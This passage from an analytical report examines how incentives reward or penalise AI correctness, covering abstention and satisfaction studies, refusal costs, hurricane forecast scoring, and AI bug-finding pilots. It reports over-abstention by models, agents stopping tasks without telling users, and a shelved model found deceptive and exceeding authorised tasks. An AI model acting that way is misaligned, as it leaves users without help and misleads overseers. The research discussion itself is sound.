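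*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared people's satisfaction with genuine answers, hallucinations and admissions that the AI could not answer. People were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with the admissions. This is a problem for a developer that relies on satisfaction scores, because a person who doesn't notice that an answer is false has no reason to mark it down.

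When the AI seldom declined to answer, explaining why it declined raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.23 to 1.91. Average satisfaction was still slightly lower than for an AI that never declined. People also did not become significantly more satisfied with the remaining answers after seeing that the AI would sometimes admit ignorance.

### Refusing on principle

A model may decline to help someone pick a lock because of its developer's policy, even if it could give correct instructions. "I don't know" means that the model lacks the answer. Both responses leave the user without an answer, but a policy refusal can also imply that the user has asked for something wrong, so evidence about one kind of response is weak evidence about the other.

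Users dislike policy refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites a 2025 analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while other replies won 36%. The analysis did not adjust for differences between the requests, so the refusals may not have caused the whole gap.

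Kireyev's own study comes closer to measuring a commercial cost. A model may refuse one request and accept a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev used old conversation logs from 15 models to compare what users did after risky requests were refused or accepted. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so the figures may not describe current models.

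A user who sends another message is also not necessarily satisfied. In one group, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the same request. The study did not measure subscription cancellations.

How a model refuses affects how people judge it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), how the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained almost none. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that gave reasons and suggested alternatives. Offering the same with an "I don't know" could make it more acceptable, as it did in the satisfaction experiment.

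### Can a company sell a model that often declines?

A chatbot that answered "I don't know" to half of its customers' questions would probably soon lose them, but benchmark figures exaggerate this problem. Test designers choose hard questions, so a model that declines 52% of SimpleQA may decline a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

How often a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong release date for a film might briefly embarrass the user, whereas a wrong drug dose could kill someone. The table uses the November figures to show the value of 100 responses from each model, counting a right answer as 1 and an abstention as 0.

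| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

The model that guesses more is worth more on these questions only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the value of a right answer. At a penalty of 9, a deployer would do better with no model than with Fable 5.1 used this way, though telling the model the penalty might improve the results.

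This calculation treats abstentions as free, which they seldom are. The customer may leave, or a member of staff may have to find the answer. If each abstention costs c, answering pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds

(L − c)/(1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75% if abstaining has no penalty and 62.5% if the penalty is 0.5. Penalizing abstention can also change which model is the better choice. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, Fable 5.1 becomes the better choice if the penalty for each unanswered question is more than about 0.3. The commercial objection is therefore right for some products, such as a trivia app whose users want an entertaining guess, and wrong for others.

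In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026), 24.1% of 170 respondents called accuracy "extremely important" in AI tools for work, compared with 8.8% for personal use. But the survey covered accuracy in general, not abstention, and respondents did not have to pay for accuracy. No study from 2026 appears to have measured how much customers would pay for a model that abstains more often when it doesn't know the answer, or how many would stop using it.

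### Abstaining too much

A low hallucination rate can mislead, because a model that declines every question never makes an error but is useless. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in November, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. These figures imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may be able to answer fewer questions than the top three models, or it may decline questions it could answer correctly.

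Penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model to abstain indiscriminately. Suppose a model in training is right 40% of the time and cannot yet distinguish its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model loses 1.4 points per answer on average, so the quickest way to improve its score is to stop answering. It then gets no further practice at making that distinction.

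A better test is whether the model is more cautious when the stakes are higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives models an explicit scoring rule and measures how far they beat a policy of always abstaining, which scores 0. Abstentions can be hard to identify, since a model can express doubt and then answer anyway. For the open model OLMo 3, two scores differed by 0.31 points per question at a threshold of 75%, and 0.27 of that came from the rule for deciding what counted as an abstention.

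The same difficulty arises when AI agents carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives credit only if an agent completes a task it should do and holds back from a matching one it shouldn't. In 17.8% of the cases that called for restraint, agents took no critical action but didn't tell the user they had stopped. The benchmark counts this as a failure because silence gives the user nothing to act on. Giving full credit for silence would noticeably change the rankings and raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24 percentage points. Even with that credit, the best of the 17 models handled both tasks in a pair correctly only 74.7% of the time.

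## When do buyers and rules reward correctness instead?

The US National Hurricane Center gains nothing from missing a storm. Its forecasts don't affect whether a hurricane arrives, the storm's path is easy to see afterwards, and the agency publishes its forecast errors. Under these conditions, a more accurate AI model went from experiment to routine use in about a year.

### Hurricane forecasts

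Every six hours during a storm, the NHC predicts its position and wind speed for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*, the agency works out each storm's actual path and measures how far each predicted position was from it. Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the agency also calculates a skill score:

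skill = 100 × (b − f) / b

Here f is the forecast's error and b is the error of a simple baseline, which predicts the storm's path from its current motion and the paths of past storms. In 2025, the NHC's 12-hour forecasts for the Atlantic were off by an average of 20 nautical miles and had a skill of 52%, so the baseline must have been off by about 42 nautical miles.

AI models had to pass the same kind of test. The NHC and its partners checked them thoroughly before using them for operational decisions, according to its science officer, Wallace Hogsett (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*). Forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025. In 2026 the NHC added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the predictions of several models (eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*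 (2026) quotes the NHC's Dan Brown on the dates).

The scores justified the decision. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the NHC's official forecasts for up to three days ahead. It did better still in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 6 its errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days, although it only matched the official forecasts of storms' strength. The 2026 figures must come mostly from the Pacific, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a quiet Atlantic season, and the first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, formed only in October.

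The forecasts for Isaias showed the same strengths and weaknesses. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The NHC's own blend of models was better at predicting the storm's strength.

Scoring path and strength separately lets forecasters use a model only for what it does well. The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted paths well in 2025, but Lowry says its predictions of strength were worse than simple climatology, a weakness that an overall grade could have hidden.

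Forecasters also accepted a model they could not fully explain, though Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that he was uncomfortable not knowing why it was right. Coverity, which sold bug-finding tools, had left out some checks partly because its customers could not understand the results. Those customers often could not quickly find out whether a reported error was real, whereas a forecaster learns within five days whether a prediction was accurate.

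Public scores also let outsiders check an agency's claims about its own performance. Hogsett asked people to focus on the official forecast because it was more skilful than any individual model. The NHC's published results for the Atlantic in 2025 show an exception for forecasts up to three days ahead.

However, Lowry writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Suppose one model puts a landfall 60 miles too far west in every update, while another alternates between 50 miles too far west and 50 miles too far east. The second has the smaller average error, but its forecast jumps 100 miles every six hours, and a mayor who followed it might order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. People in the storm's path would probably prefer the steadier forecast.

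The National Hurricane Center has other advantages besides public scoring. It is a public agency that does not depend on pleasing the people it warns, and nobody can make it pay for hurricane damage by proving that it knew the storm was coming. A food plant with the same scoring system would still have to pay for its recalls.

### How feedback affects what a seller reports

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) why it matters whether customers later learn the truth. They modelled a news outlet whose readers want accurate news but cannot tell how good the outlet is. A good outlet always knows the truth, while an ordinary one relies on sources that are sometimes wrong. When a report contradicts what readers believe, the readers reasonably suspect a mistake. An ordinary outlet that wants to look good therefore slants its reports towards readers' beliefs,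 even though readers get no pleasure from being agreed with.

Suppose readers think a local factory is 70% likely to be clean. Suppose also that half of all outlets are good, and that an ordinary outlet's sources are right 80% of the time. The table, calculated from a simplified version of the model, shows what readers conclude if every outlet reports what it finds.

| What readers see | Chance that the outlet is good |
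|---|---|
| "Clean", and the truth never comes out | 53% |
| "Polluting", and the truth never comes out | 44% |
| A report that proves right | 56% |
| A report that proves wrong | 0% |

An ordinary outlet whose sources say that the factory is polluting should think they are 63% likely to be right. If the truth never comes out, reporting the pollution lowers the outlet's reputation by nine points. If the truth always comes out, an honest report leaves the outlet with an average reputation of 35%, compared with 20% for a false one. Honest reporting is therefore better for the outlet's reputation if readers learn the truth more than about 38% of the time.

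Gentzkow and Shapiro found that competition can also reduce bias, because an independent rival makes readers more likely to learn the truth. But feedback helps only when customers are worse off believing something false. Competition had the opposite effect among New York's emissions stations, where customers wanted their cars to pass whether or not they deserved to.

By this logic, the incentive for a chatbot to be honest is stronger when a user asks about code, which they can run, than when they ask who was right in a quarrel, which they may never find out.

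Feedback on only one of the options can also mislead. Besanson and Todeschini cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm make even small errors abandoned it for human forecasters who did worse. The NHC avoids this by scoring its own forecasters and every model on the same storms.

### Do businesses demand more accuracy?

A business that pays for its AI's mistakes has a direct reason to want fewer of them. Suppose one model makes an error in 15% of tasks and another in 5%. The better model is worth up to $2 more per task if each error costs the business $20, but only a cent more if each error costs 10 cents.

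People say that accuracy matters more to them at work than in private life. In the survey by Besanson and Todeschini, 67% of respondents called accuracy very or extremely important in AI tools for work, and 33% said the same of tools for private life. Each person answered for both settings, so the difference cannot be due to different kinds of people using AI in each. Of those who called accuracy "extremely important" in only one setting, 29 chose work and 3 chose private life.

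However, the sample is small and includes only 170 of the 300 participants. It is unclear why the other 130 were left out, since the paper's count of missing answers implies that at most 28% of participants, or about 85 people, skipped either question. The answers date from September 2024. People who relied more on AI at work were also less likely to set a stricter standard for work than for private life, which fits poorly with the idea that exposure to errors makes people more demanding.

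The respondents also may not have been buyers. An employee may want an accurate tool, while the manager who chooses it focuses on price. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers observed businesses choosing between models that differ only in accuracy.

### Fewer findings, with fixes

Software maintainers who turn away accurate reports of flaws often lack time to fix them. The code-hosting site GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried to reduce that work in a 2026 pilot. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

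商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

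They must therefore have accepted at least 56% of the reports. By comparison, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November. Another Microsoft effort with the same tool did about as well as the pilot. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes from 59 reports (64%) on the core of the Linux operating system.

The comparison with Anthropic does not isolate the effect of supplying fixes, because the pilot did not include projects that received the same findings without the extra help. All six projects came from a GitHub programme that funds open-source security, so their maintainers may have had more time or interest than most. Microsoft, which announced a new version of its security model at the same time, also has a commercial interest in good results.

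The pilot still required manual checks, which took about two days per project. If all seven researchers worked on both days, that comes to 84 working days, or nearly seven hours per report. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the projects, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to understand a report before starting on a fix. At 30 minutes each, 2,000 raw findings would have taken maintainers 1,000 hours, so the checks probably saved time overall, but only because Microsoft paid for them.

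Cutting thousands of findings to 99 may have removed real flaws along with false alarms and duplicates. The maintainers in effect received a less sensitive detector with a much higher positive predictive value, and they found it more useful.

Supplying fixes helps only if the fixes work. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study which found that half of AI-written security patches don't work. A maintainer who receives such patches has to test all of them and then write about half of the fixes anyway.

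### The release that OpenAI shelved

A developer can also hold back a model despite the commercial cost. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

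After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise here. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

The delay probably did OpenAI only modest harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) records the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long for a replacement. Many business customers would also have objected to a model that deceived them or exceeded its instructions, so releasing it might have hurt OpenAI more than delaying it did. The decision shows that a leading developer will postpone a product over honesty, but not that it would pass the harder test of keeping an honest model on sale while customers left for a more flattering one. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself, so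 under more pressure it could lower the standard or judge more leniently.

### Which remedies have been tested?

Each remedy below addresses a different reason for penalizing correctness, so one that helps an overloaded team may not help a company that fears a lawsuit.

| Remedy | What it is meant to change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rank findings and supply fixes | The work that each true finding creates | A pilot with six projects and no comparison group |
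| Protect early adopters from liability | The legal risk of knowing | Proposed only |
| Adjust metrics for how hard people look | The penalty for a longer list of problems | Used to score forecasts, apparently untested as a way to encourage better detection |
| Pay evaluators independently | The evaluator's need to please the customer | A randomised experiment with pollution auditors, not with AI |

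Legal protection is the easiest of these measures to get wrong. Alexander and colleagues propose making it temporary, and they give a reason the problem might be temporary too. An early adopter has to compete with firms that don't bear the tool's extra costs, but once the whole industry uses the tool, companies can build those costs into their prices.

In the earlier lettuce example, the plant recalls a contaminated batch for $300,000 because knowingly shipping it would cost an average of $600,000. Suppose a new law requires courts to ignore an AI's warnings. The plant can now buy the camera for the labour it saves without added legal risk. But knowingly shipping a contaminated batch now costs only $100,000, the same as shipping it unknowingly, so the plant will ship every batch that the camera flags. More firms adopt the technology, but the lettuce is no safer. Weaker legal protection can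 have the same effect, because the plant stops recalling lettuce once victims have less than a 30% chance of winning a lawsuit over a batch it knew was contaminated.

Lawmakers could instead protect only companies that act on the warnings. That would preserve the recalls, but a recall would still cost the plant more than not knowing about the contamination, so the plant would have no more reason to buy the camera than before. Conditional protection is more promising for warnings that a company investigates and reasonably judges to be false, because the company could keep an honest record of them without giving evidence to an opponent. To persuade the plant to look for real contamination, the law would have to make ignorance more expensive or help pay for recalls.

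Changing a metric can be simpler. The Coverity customer whose error count jumped after an upgrade could also have run the old version of the tool on the repaired program. In the worked example from that case, the old version would have found 1,920 errors, down from 2,400, so the manager's chart would have shown the staff's 20% improvement.

Hospitals cannot go back and scan the same patients less carefully. Adjusting for the number of scans by dividing blood clots by scans creates a new bias, because a hospital could improve its figure by scanning healthy people. In the Medicare data, the hospitals that scanned most had about half as many blood clots per scan as those that scanned least.

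The NHC's adjustment is well tested, but its baseline is a much better guide to a season's difficulty for short forecasts than for long ones. Cangialosi and colleagues cite an internal study of 1990 to 2009 in which the baseline's errors accounted for 67% of the yearly variation in official path errors at 24 hours but only 23% at five days. Penalizing wrong answers in AI benchmarks also changes the metric, but its effect on what developers build is still unclear.

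The strongest evidence is for paying evaluators independently, and it comes from the Gujarat audits, which relied on engineers who could repeat the measurements. Chatbot advice about a marriage or a career is much harder to check this way, because there may be no agreed right answer to pay the evaluator for reaching. An independent evaluator also needs a client who wants the truth, and a regulator or lender rewarded for quick approvals may not want it.
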